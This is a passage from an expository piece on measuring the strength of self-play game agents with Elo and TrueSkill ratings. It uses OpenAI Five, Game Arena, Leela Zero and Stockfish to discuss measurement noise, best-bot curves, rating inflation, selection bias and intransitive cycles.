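The 2-point estimate is rough. If the four runs are random draws from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 7.5 points. The runs were small, with an eighth as much data per training step as the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch, and they covered only early training. Berner and colleagues say that repeating runs the size of OpenAI Five would have been prohibitively expensive, so nobody knows how much the final rating of 254 would have varied. They still used the 2-point figure to calculate error bars for experiments that compared how soon runs reached a given rating.

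### Rating a whole population at once

A frozen pool works well for following one agent over time. A team can rank many already trained agents by having them play each other and rating them all together. Straka and colleagues did this with 120 agent versions in a full round-robin, where every agent plays every other. That makes 7,140 pairs, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

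Random pairings require fewer contests than a full round-robin. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) rated 105 agents that wrestled in a simulated sumo ring. The agents combined three body types, seven designs and five stages of training. A full round-robin would have had 5,460 pairings, but they drew 1,000 at random. Each pairing was a contest of 100 rounds, during which both agents could adapt to each other, and counted as one result. They used the same starting σ and β that OpenAI later used for Dota 2.

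With 1,000 contests, each of the 105 agents played about 19 on average. Even if all of an agent's opponents had been equally strong and their ratings exact, its own rating would have had a standard error of about 1.7 points, several times OpenAI's measurement noise. That error is too large to separate agents with similar ratings, but small enough to compare groups. Agents trained specifically to adapt to new opponents had consistently higher ratings than the others.

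Al-Shedivat and colleagues then compared the designs without ratings. They made ten copies of each agent, matched agents at random, removed the losers and duplicated the winners. After ten rounds, the agents trained to adapt dominated the population, in line with the ratings.

A fixed pool of agents is worth reusing when people judge the results, because each comparison takes up their time. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published comparisons among 17 agents on Minecraft tasks, such as making a waterfall and photographing it. Judges watched videos of two agents and decided which had done the task better, and TrueSkill converted their decisions into ratings. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours of work. Other researchers can test a new agent against the existing videos without repeating that work.

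The pool's 17 agents include one that acts at random and two human experts. On a rescaled version of TrueSkill, the random agent scored −1.35, the best program 0.73, and the two humans 2.17 and 2.43. The gap between the best program and the humans is a weakness of the pool, because a new agent rated in that gap would have no close opponents.

### Live leaderboards

TextArena, a collection of text-based games for language models, has a live leaderboard, where agents keep arriving and no agent's rating is fixed. According to *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), every model starts with TrueSkill's default μ and σ, and its rating changes after every match. By the time of the paper, 283 models had played. All human players share one entry, "Humanity", so its rating depends on which people are playing.

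Kaggle runs programming contests on the same principle. The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?* gives the rules of one, held from June to August 2026, in which teams wrote programs to play the Pokémon card game. The programs played each other continuously, Kaggle's own rating system ranked them in real time, and each team could submit up to five programs a day. If a team stopped submitting, its program could fall in the ranking as rivals improved.

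This is reasonable for a contest, which aims to find the best program in the current field. It would be a serious flaw in a training run, because a falling rating could mean either that the agent had become worse or that its opponents had improved.

Game Arena has changed how it rates models as it has grown. When it launched in 2025, it ranked models at chess by having every pair play over a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Kelly reported that in February 2026 chess had an Elo rating, while the party game Werewolf had a separate "Equilibrium Rating". By November 2026, Game Arena was combining ten games into one rating and no longer had every pair of models play equally often.

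Plomecka and colleagues describe the November rules, under which most games start with a target of 40 matches per pair of models, with each model going first in half of them. A scheduling program runs about every four minutes and uses the results so far to estimate the confidence level for which model in each pair is better. The target stays at its full size up to 95% confidence, then falls to 78% of that size at 98%, about half at 99%, and zero near certainty.

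Like OpenAI's 10-point limit, this rule concentrates games on pairs whose results are uncertain. Pairs within 40 Elo points played about 96% of their maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. Game Arena ran 147,015 matches in total; treating all pairs equally would have required 384,200.

Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full round-robin of 6,120 games. The scheduler needed only 1,462 of those games and found the same top five every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs found the same top five in about 55% of attempts.

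For each release, Game Arena refits all its ratings to the accumulated results rather than updating them after each game. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula for win probabilities as Elo. To estimate uncertainty, it draws 500 random resamples of its recorded matches and refits the ratings to each.

The resulting 95% intervals average about 14 Elo points wide, with 3,700 to 10,800 matches per model. OpenAI's 750 games per version would give an interval about 50 Elo points wide. Like OpenAI's measurement noise, these intervals cover only luck in the matches, not how much a model's rating would vary if its developer trained it again.

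Refitting all the ratings when new models arrive could shift the whole scale, so the zero point has to be fixed. Game Arena does this by holding constant the average rating of 15 models that have remained unchanged since the first release. Individual ratings can still move. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the first release of 23 models with 310.6 points but had 283.6 in the next release, which included 39 models. Its weights had not changed, so the drop must have come from new opponents, additional games or changes in the test conditions. Game Arena also retested eight of the older models with updated software. In the ranking of the 15 unchanged models, none moved by more than one place.

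An agent's rating on a live leaderboard also depends on the rating formula. Straka and colleagues entered their Generals.io agent on the game's public ladder, where it won 946 of 1,147 games. They then recomputed the ratings with other methods, and the agent came first every time. It also had winning records of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two highest-rated humans, and those results don't depend on any rating formula.

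## What a best-bot curve shows over time

A best-bot curve plots the highest rating a project has reached against time or computing power. In the caption to its August 2017 chart, OpenAI called the graph "surprisingly linear, meaning the team improved the bot exponentially over time", and Brockman repeated the point to Y Combinator. The bot's odds of winning did grow roughly exponentially, but this does not mean that its knowledge of the game did.

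### What a straight line means

An Elo rating is the logarithm of another number, a player's strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the relation as follows, with γ for strength and R for rating:

$$R = 400 \log_{10}\gamma, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}$$

A player's strength, γ, is like the number of tickets they hold in a lottery where one draw decides the winner. If an agent's rating rises by the same number of points every week, its strength grows by a constant factor each week. Each version then has the same win rate against the version from a week earlier, and the agent's odds of beating any fixed opponent grow exponentially.

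This is only approximately true in TrueSkill, because its bell curve gives big upsets a lower probability than Elo's formula does. The table shows an imaginary agent that starts 400 Elo points below a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a week. The TrueSkill column converts those gains at about one β per 200 Elo points, the rate that holds near an even match.

| Week | Elo lead | Odds of winning, Elo | Odds of winning, TrueSkill | Win rate, Elo |
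|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | even | even | 50% |
| 6 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 97% |

Under Elo, the odds of winning multiply by 3.2 every two weeks, while under TrueSkill they multiply by about 5 in the last two weeks, and that factor keeps growing as the lead widens. A straight TrueSkill line therefore implies odds that eventually grow faster than exponentially.

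The same ten weeks of progress form a straight line when plotted as a rating, an exponential curve as odds and an S-shaped curve as a win rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. It examines whether AI systems trained on a small fixed budget will eventually catch up with systems whose budgets keep growing. The systems with growing budgets can stay ahead forever in strength, which has no upper limit in some games, but the gap in win rate against a fixed opponent closes because no system can win more than 100% of games. For example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program has no advantage for that purpose.

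"Exponential" therefore describes the odds scale. The 2017 agent's progress looks different when measured in the game's own units, such as last hits, a basic Dota 2 skill. A last hit is the blow that kills an enemy unit and earns gold for it. OpenAI reported that its hand-written program got 70 last hits in ten minutes with no opponent. The best learning agent got about 97, by extrapolation, and the theoretical maximum is 101. No agent can improve exponentially at a skill with a ceiling that close, but small gains in such skills can still greatly improve its odds of winning.

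OpenAI Five's final rating of 254 implies odds of beating the random agent that are too high to test. If every 8.3 points multiply the odds by four, as Berner and colleagues say, the odds would be roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1. TrueSkill's own formula, with performance noise as the only uncertainty, gives about 10⁴⁰⁵ to 1. No feasible number of games could show which figure is closer, or whether a random agent could ever win, since even OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of self-play amount to only about 500 million games. The test games do measure win rates between agents of similar strength.

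A straight line also doesn't show what caused the improvement. According to Brockman, some points on the 2017 curve came from running the same experiment for longer, typically up to two weeks, and many others came from new ideas, added features or the removal of unnecessary components. The slope reflects the agent's learning, the team's engineering and the growth of the team's computing power. A rating can rise without further training. Straka and colleagues found that, after the early part of training, their agent was about 65 Elo points stronger on average when it used network parameters averaged over recent training instead of the latest ones.

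### Why the record never falls

A best-bot curve cannot go down. If a new version is worse than the best one so far, the project keeps the old one and the curve stays flat. A month of failed experiments looks the same as a month without any, and the curve doesn't show whether the current training run has got worse.

The record also tends to be too high, because the version with the highest rating has usually been lucky in its test games. Suppose ten versions are equally strong and each rating has a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the record will be about 0.8 points too high on average. With a hundred equal versions the expected excess is about 1.25 points, so the curve would rise as versions were added even though none was stronger than the others.

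The upward bias from lucky readings matters most when progress is slow. At OpenAI Five's average pace of 1.4 points a day, better versions soon overtake a lucky reading, and the bias stays at a fraction of a point. On a plateau, a lucky reading can remain the record for weeks. Developers can remove the bias by testing the record holder again and using only the new result. Keeping the higher of the two results adds to the bias.

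The same effect can distort public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots using people's votes on which of two answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points.

Choosing the best of several training runs is different, because the runs differ in strength. OpenAI's four identical runs had ratings with a standard deviation of about 2 points. With the same spread, a team that trained ten agents with identical settings could expect the best to be about 3 points above the average. Nearly all of that lead would be real if the measurement error were about 0.3 points, so a team that wants to win a match should use that agent.

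But suppose the team had tried a different idea in each of the ten runs, and none of the ideas had any effect. The best agent would still be about 3 points above the average, and the best-bot curve might rise. The team would have a stronger agent but could easily make the mistake of crediting the idea tried in that run. If it trained several more agents with the same idea, their average would probably be about 3 points below the best agent's rating.

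An experiment by Straka and colleagues shows how the top of the ranking can mislead. They tested a shortcut in which the agent learns only from the moves whose results differed most from its predictions. The experiment compared keeping 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the moves, with five training runs at each setting. Three of the five runs at 25% finished above every run at any other setting, so a best-bot curve would have made 25% the clear winner. But another run at 25% ended low, and the evidence for 25% in particular was not statistically significant. The evidence for using the shortcut at all was much stronger, since 13 of the 15 runs that used it finished above all five that did not.

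### The 2017 curve and the human results

OpenAI published a dated table of results against human players alongside its 2017 chart. The table gives each opponent's matchmaking rating (MMR), which Valve calculates from ordinary Dota 2 games. At the time, 15% of players were below 1,500, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | The tester said he was improving faster than the agent |
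| Early June | Tester | 1,500 | The agent won |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | The agent was winning most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | The agent narrowly won for the first time |
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | The agent won 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, a professional | 8,500 | The agent won 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C, a professional | 8,900 | The agent won 3–0 |
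| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | 10,000 | The agent won 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-on-one player | 8,300 | The agent won 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | The agent won 2–0 |

Both the TrueSkill ratings and the results against humans show the agent improving, but the improvement looks more sudden in the human results. The TrueSkill line is nearly straight, with no leap in early summer, yet in little more than a month the agent went from beating a player near the bottom fifth to winning a game against one in the top 0.01%. Most Dota 2 players are bunched in the middle of the skill range, so an agent that improves steadily will overtake a large share of them in a short time.

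MMR is an imperfect guide to one-on-one play because most Dota 2 games are between teams. Arteezy had a higher MMR than Sumail, but he and their coach both expected Sumail to beat the agent. The professionals who played on 7 August had predicted the same.

Some of the last steps on the curve can be compared with human results. After Arteezy's games on 9 August, an update to the part of the system that handled the opening moments added one TrueSkill point. Further training before Sumail's match added two more. If the team used the default β, the combined 3-point gain means a win rate of about 70% over the earlier version. Sumail lost all six games against the new version, then won two out of three against the previous day's version.

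This could easily be luck, though it looks like a much bigger jump than 3 points. If Sumail were as strong as the older version, he would have a 70% chance of losing each game to the newer one, and about an 11% chance of losing six in a row. The next day's version won 60% of its games against the one that had beaten him, which corresponds to another 1.5 points.

Before the event, OpenAI's team knew the rating was rising but still put its chances against the professionals at 50/50. The team had computed the ratings from games between agents, and its main link to strong human players was one semi-professional tester. More test games between agents would not have helped much, because the team needed to know where the professionals stood on the agents' scale.

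If the agent's rating were exactly 85 and the professionals' ratings could be anywhere from 75 to 95, the agent's chance of winning a game with the default β would be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Only games against professionals could narrow that range, and the first took place on 7 August.

Ratings from different games cannot be compared either. On the one-on-one scale, OpenAI put semi-professional play at 70 and its best agent at 90. On the five-player scale, the hand-written program that lost to amateurs rated about 105. That program was far weaker by human standards than the agent that beat Dendi, but its rating is higher because it was measured in a different game against a different pool.

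### Rating against computing power

If a team doubles its number of machines, its agent's rating will usually rise faster per week, even if the agent learns no more from each game. Plotting the rating against the total computation used in training separates the effect of more machines from that of better learning. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, measuring computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

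The curve rises quickly to about 200, then much more slowly to 254 at about 770 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues suspect that the early rise reflects the scale, since learning to beat bad agents consistently is easier than learning to beat good ones. Equal steps in rating mean equal win rates, but they can require very different amounts of training. (A late upturn, at around 600, probably owes something to a game update.)

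The gains made during the slow part of the curve made a large difference against human players. OpenAI Five lost at The International in August 2018, then won all ten of its recorded games against three professional teams before it met OG. OpenAI attributed the change mainly to the extra training compute, and reported that the final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. Those games used the newest release of Dota 2, which favoured the final version.

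The compute axis includes the compute used to develop the system as well as to train the agent. OpenAI changed the network or its surroundings more than twenty times during the run, using a method it called surgery to adapt the trained network without starting again. To check the method, it then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and game version. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun, which won 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, used about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of OpenAI Five's total.

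OpenAI Five had levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached after training from scratch, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. OpenAI Five's curve was therefore a poor guide to what the final method could achieve. A flat best-bot curve may mean that one agent is stuck, even if the method and the game allow much stronger play. Rerun relied on lessons from the longer run, so it does not show that OpenAI could have completed the whole project with a fifth of the compute.

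The choice of horizontal axis can also reverse a comparison. OpenAI found that, early in training, using eight times as much data per step cut the number of steps an agent needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about 2.5. The larger amount looks much better on a plot against steps but worse on a plot against compute, because the agent needs about 8/2.5, or 3.2, times as much compute in total. The learning shortcut that Straka and colleagues tested added 150 to 250 Elo points after 24 hours, but made little difference when they compared agents trained on the same amount of game data.

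### What board games show about scaling

Board-game agents take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds and measure how rating depends on the amount used. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 agent versions and set perfect play at 0 Elo.

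In each run, the rating barely rose at first, then climbed steadily and levelled off. Jones took the highest rating across all runs at each level of compute to form a best-bot curve, called the frontier. On the rising part of the frontier, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points. By the Elo formula, an agent with twice its opponent's compute would win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

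Jones compares this with a simple game suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins two thirds of the time. Training may similarly give a Hex agent a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence.

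Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55. Ten times as much compute therefore added about 220 Elo points, less than half the figure for Hex, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about 59% of the time. They do not know why the games differ, though they also scaled up their networks differently from Jones.

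A frontier made from the best runs could exaggerate what a typical run achieves. Neumann and Gros trained each type of agent six times and repeated the analysis using the average of the runs. The same relation held, so choosing the luckiest agents did not produce it.

Such regularity lets developers estimate how much compute they will need for a desired rating, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. The estimate fails near perfect play, where the line has to flatten. Neumann and Gros confirmed that their Connect Four agents had plateaued near perfect play by testing them against a program that plays perfectly. The largest agents came within 10 Elo points of that program. Nobody has such a program for Dota 2, so a plateau there is much harder to interpret.

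The ceiling also depends on the game. In Hex, each one-step increase in board size widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points. A 500-point gain could therefore cover the whole gap on a tiny board but only a small part of it on a large one.

For agents that search through possible moves, the rating also depends on how much they search during a game. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it with different amounts of search against the program Stockfish.

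| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network was the same in every row, so none of the 1,593-point rise came from further training. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, but the gains clearly shrink. A project that gave its agent more search halfway through could therefore produce a rising best-bot curve without any learning. Jones found that training and search could substitute for each other in Hex, where ten times as much training compute made up for using about a fifteenth as much search compute.

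## Ratings that rise because the game or the pool has changed

Rating inflation is a rise in rating caused by a change in the game, the pool or the method rather than by better play. Self-play projects are prone to it because they mostly test an agent against its own earlier versions, often while the game and the software are still changing. In the Dota 2 project, the clearest cause was new releases of the game. In Go, the best-measured case comes from a long chain of tests between closely related networks.

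### Updates to Dota 2

OpenAI Five's training run spanned three major updates to Dota 2. The team moved to version 7.19 on 17 August 2018, to 7.20 on 20 December, and to 7.21 on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG. It also added heroes, items and actions during the run. The team upgraded the code of old agents so they could still run, but those agents had never trained on the new version. Two agents from different periods must play each other on a single version of the game, which gives an advantage to the one that trained on it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this caused "metric inflation for newer agents".

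Freezing the reference agents' ratings doesn't prevent a game update from inflating later ratings. Suppose the current agent and a saved reference agent are equally strong and both are rated 220. After an update, both play equally badly, so they still split their games and the current agent's rating stays at 220. The current agent then trains until it plays the new game as well as it played the old one. If it now wins 80% of its games against the reference agent, its rating rises by about 5 points, although it has only regained the skill it lost in the update. The higher rating correctly predicts who would win in the updated game, but it overstates how much the agent has improved since before the update.

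For the published curve, OpenAI tested all versions of the agent on game release 7.21d with the final set of items and actions. Berner and colleagues say the curve is therefore "biased against earlier models", and they believe this contributed to the upturn at around 600 petaflop/s-days. Two large changes happened at about that point. On 14 December the team gave the agent control of buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. Six days later, release 7.20 introduced new items, an extra item slot and a changed map. Versions of the agent saved before these changes were tested with an action and a map they had never practised on. Part of the upturn therefore reflects the agent starting to train under conditions closer to those of the test. OpenAI did not publish ratings of the same agents on an older release, so the size of that part is unknown.

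The comparison with Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch, may have a similar bias. Rerun trained on the final version of the game throughout, while OpenAI Five trained on it only for the last few weeks. Rerun's 98% win rate may be partly due to this difference in training.

Game updates also make the results against humans harder to interpret. When OpenAI Five lost at The International on 22 and 23 August 2018, it had been training on version 7.19 for less than a week. It had also just switched from playing with several couriers (units that deliver items) per team to playing with one. A rating measured on version 7.21d cannot show how well that agent played the game as it was in August 2018.

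### Leela Zero's scale

Inflation can happen even in Go, where the rules stay the same. An agent that trains on its own games learns to exploit mistakes that related versions of itself make, but other programs may not make them. Leela Zero, a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, rated each new network from its match against the previous best, on a scale that started at 0 for random play. According to the forum discussion *How strong is leela zero actually?*, the project's website eventually showed a rating of about 15,000, three times AlphaGo Zero's. One commenter nevertheless put Leela Zero at about the level of AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program.

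The project also played matches against ELF v0, a fixed network from Facebook. Uberdude collected the results in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a 2018 thread on a Go forum. ELF's rating in the table is Leela Zero's rating plus the lead implied by ELF's win rate.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's implied rating | ELF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
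| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

Leela Zero's own rating rose by 1,506 points, but its deficit against ELF shrank by only 322, about a fifth as much. ELF therefore appeared to gain 1,184 points, although it had not changed. The network tested on 30 July even did worse against ELF than the one tested the day before, despite having a higher rating.

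Much of this inflation probably came from luck in the promotion matches. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 55% of about 400 games. A forum member calculated that a network no stronger than the current best would pass about one time in 39, and would then appear on the chart about 35 points higher.

Small real improvements also look larger than they are. If every candidate were truly 10 Elo points stronger than the current best, only about 8% would pass the test, and those would show an average lead of about 42 points. Luck would therefore inflate the scale about fourfold. These errors added up on Leela Zero's scale because each network's lucky margin became part of the starting point for the next. When a project instead tests each version against a frozen pool, a lucky result affects only that version's rating.

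Another member, Bill Spight, thought the networks had improved at certain shared strengths while keeping weaknesses that ELF could use. Both explanations fit the table, and the matches against ELF can't show which is right. ELF was also not fully independent of Leela Zero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, notes that Leela Zero trained at various points on data from ELF networks. That training may have helped Leela Zero against ELF in particular.

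Despite the known inflation in its ratings, Leela Zero was improving. ELF's win rate against it fell from 93% to about 70% in less than four months. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) also reports that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks confirmed real gains.

### Chess programs on independent lists

Ratings of the chess program Stockfish show much less sign of inflation. Its developers measure each release against an earlier one, and volunteers at the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) separately test it against hundreds of other programs. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 Elo points over version 17, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 over the same version, so version 18 should be about 26 points stronger than 17.1.

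CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces, allows a rough check. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) puts Stockfish 17.1 nine points below a rival program, Torch v4. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 above the same version of Torch by 12 points. Stockfish thus gained 21 points on an outside program, close to the developers' figure of 26. Each of the four ratings has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so the margin on the gain is almost 20. The check could miss moderate inflation, but a fivefold exaggeration like Leela Zero's would have left a gain of only about 5 points.

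Differences in testing and training may explain the gap. The Stockfish figures compare two releases directly, not through a chain of dozens of promotions, and the project typically needs tens of thousands of games for an accurate measurement. Stockfish also learns from a separate project, since its networks train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. The latest release, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points over version 18 in the developers' tests. CCRL had only begun testing it when the September list came out.

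Stockfish 12, an older release, seems to have gained at least as much against other engines as in internal tests. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported an internal test gain of about 130 points over Stockfish 11. RogerC's *Stockfish 12 dominating CCRL* gave Stockfish 12 a rating of 3,690 on CCRL's blitz list, and rebel13.nl's *stockfish handicap matches* gives Stockfish 11 a rating of 3,534 on a CCRL list at a similar speed. The difference is 156 points, though the two ratings may come from different dates or hardware. Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network for judging positions, which is likely to help against any opponent.

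Testing a program against other versions of itself can also understate progress. If the previous version can't exploit a certain weakness, fixing that weakness will barely change the score between the two versions but may win many games against other programs. In *Issue with self play testing*, a discussion among chess programmers, participants warn that testing a program only against itself can both hide its weaknesses and underestimate a gain. One of them tested every change against both his program's previous version and Stockfish.

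The choice of openings affects the comparison too. According to the Stockfish project's documentation, the best programs draw nearly all their games against equals from balanced positions, which compresses the rating gaps. In its example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but works out at only about 60 Elo points. Starting from positions that favour one side produces fewer draws and larger gaps. In the forum discussion *The Stockfish ELO problem*, Ed, a tester who runs his own rating list, points out that CCRL uses normal openings and that lists with unusual openings show Stockfish's progress clearly. A smaller gain on an independent list therefore does not by itself prove inflation.

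Leela Chess Zero had a cruder self-play scale. In the forum discussion *LCZero* (2018), one participant explained that the project accepted every new network, even if it did worse than its predecessor. He thought the self-play rating was useful for checking recent progress but could not be used to compare networks 50 to 70 versions apart. In *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, AlwaysHasIt listed each network's self-play rating next to its estimated CCRL rating, to help users find changes that self-play ratings alone did not show.

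### Drift in live pools

In a live pool, ratings can drift even if no agent changes. Traditional Elo moves points from the loser to the winner, so when a player leaves with fewer points than they arrived with, the other players keep the difference. Suppose 100 programs have an average rating of 1,500. Ten newcomers start at 1,500, lose 300 points each to the original programs and leave. The original programs have gained 3,000 points in total, and their average is now 1,530. If the newcomers had gained points before leaving, the average would have fallen.

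Refitting all the ratings at once avoids this leak, but they still depend on which agents are in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, the Elo ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly when the set of agents under test changed.

Ratings on CCRL's Fischer Random list have changed little. Stockfish 18 went from 4,103 in February 2026 (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, 2026) to 4,093 in September. Torch v4 went from 4,090 in December to 4,081. Both changes are within the margins of error. CCRL rates engines on a separate scale for Chess324, another game with shuffled starting positions, and Stockfish 18's rating there was 3,829 in September.

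### Remedies and their costs

Testing every version of the agent on one release of the game, as OpenAI did, puts all the ratings on the same scale. However, the team has to keep old agents working and replay their games, and the result still favours agents that trained on that release. Testing on an older release as well would show how much the release matters. Suppose a new agent beats an old one in 90% of games on the new release and 70% on the old. With OpenAI's β, the new agent leads by about 7.6 points on the new release and 3.1 on the old, so the choice of release changes its lead by about 4.5 points. Testing on both releases doubles the number of games, and new actions may not exist in the older one. OpenAI could still run an older release for some time after an update. In January 2019, OpenAI Five played the professional team SG Esports twice on version 7.19 and twice on 7.20.

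Chess testers have a similar problem with hardware, because a faster computer lets a program search more positions. According to Banks, CCRL adjusts for this in its main lists by matching playing speed to that of one older processor, using Stockfish 10 as the benchmark.

Testing against a fixed opponent, or anchor, prevents errors from building up along a chain of comparisons. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), from the testing site NCM, describes playing each development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, though the site's newest tests use Stockfish 15. An anchor becomes less informative as the program gets much stronger, and replacing it requires linking the old rating scale to the new one. Stockfish 14 is also an earlier version of the same program, so games against it can't reveal a weakness that all the versions share.

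*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization* warns that adding biased or redundant agents to a pool can distort Elo ratings even when the anchors are fixed. It therefore relies mainly on win rates and presents Elo only as a supplement. It calculates each agent's Elo from its win rate against one baseline program, which it rates at 1,000. Other agents can't affect a rating calculated this way, but an agent that wins every game gets an infinite rating.

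Matches against outside opponents are the most direct check on whether gains carry over. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* tested KataGo against Leela Zero and ELF. KataGo then won three further matches of 400 games against ELF, played with different limits on search and thinking time. Such tests require strong independent programs, but the Dota 2 project's only strong outside opponents were humans, who could play far fewer games. An outside program also becomes less independent if developers start training on its games, as Leela Zero's developers did with ELF's games.

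Estimating all the ratings together can correct much of the chance error that builds up along a chain of versions, provided that distant versions have played each other. The SAI project did this for Go on a 7×7 board, running round-robin tournaments between networks and fitting all the results at once. TrueSkill Through Time does something similar for players whose skill changes. The extra games take computing time, and each new batch of results can change old ratings, including those a team has already charted. The method cannot remove the advantage of having trained on the current release of the game, or reveal a weakness that no opponent in the recorded games has exploited.

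## Cycles and duplicates that one number cannot represent

Suppose agent A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 90% against A, forming a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so a rating system gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points. Playing more games would shrink TrueSkill's σ, making the ratings look well measured, but it wouldn't correct the predictions.

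### What one extra copy does

The table shows each agent's win rate against the others when we add an exact copy of A and all four agents play each other equally often.

| Agent | Against A | Against the copy | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Copy of A | 50% | – | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 10% | – | 90% | 37% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 10% | – | 63% |

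C now leads and B is last, although no agent has changed. C gained because the pool now contains a second A, and C usually beats A. Elo ratings fitted to these results put C about 72 points above the two As and B about 72 points below them. These ratings predict that C will beat B in 70% of games, but C wins only 10%.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives a similar example and points out that many copies of a weak opponent can inflate an agent's Elo rating. This matters most when a training method uses Elo to decide which agents to keep.

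Duplicate agents give some results more weight than others, but this affects Elo ratings only when no set of ratings can fit every result.

Successive versions of one agent are nearly copies of each other, and they made up most of OpenAI's reference pool. Suppose all the reference agents near one level play like A. With OpenAI's β, a new agent that plays like C wins 90% of its test games and gets a rating about 7.5 points above theirs. One that plays like B loses 90% and gets a rating about 7.5 points below. The 15-point gap predicts that C would beat B more than 99% of the time. In fact B would win 90% of their games, but a team that chose by rating alone would keep C and discard B.

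### Ratings that depend on the schedule

The choice of pairings can distort ratings even when no agent is duplicated. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if the Elo formula cannot fit the true win rates exactly, the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays.

In the three-agent cycle, changing the schedule can move an agent from first place to last. If A and C each play only B, A is rated 382 Elo points above B, and B 382 above C. A then leads C by 763 points, although C would beat A nine times out of ten. If A and B both play only C, B comes first and A last. Hamilton and colleagues also proved that each schedule leads to a single set of final ratings, provided the games connect all the players. The ratings therefore settle normally and do not show that another schedule would have produced a different order.

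OpenAI's 10-point limit on rating gaps kept its test games informative, but because of it, new versions rarely played much older agents. If training had made the agent forget how to beat an opponent rated 60 points lower, these tests would probably not have shown it.

### Splitting the results in two

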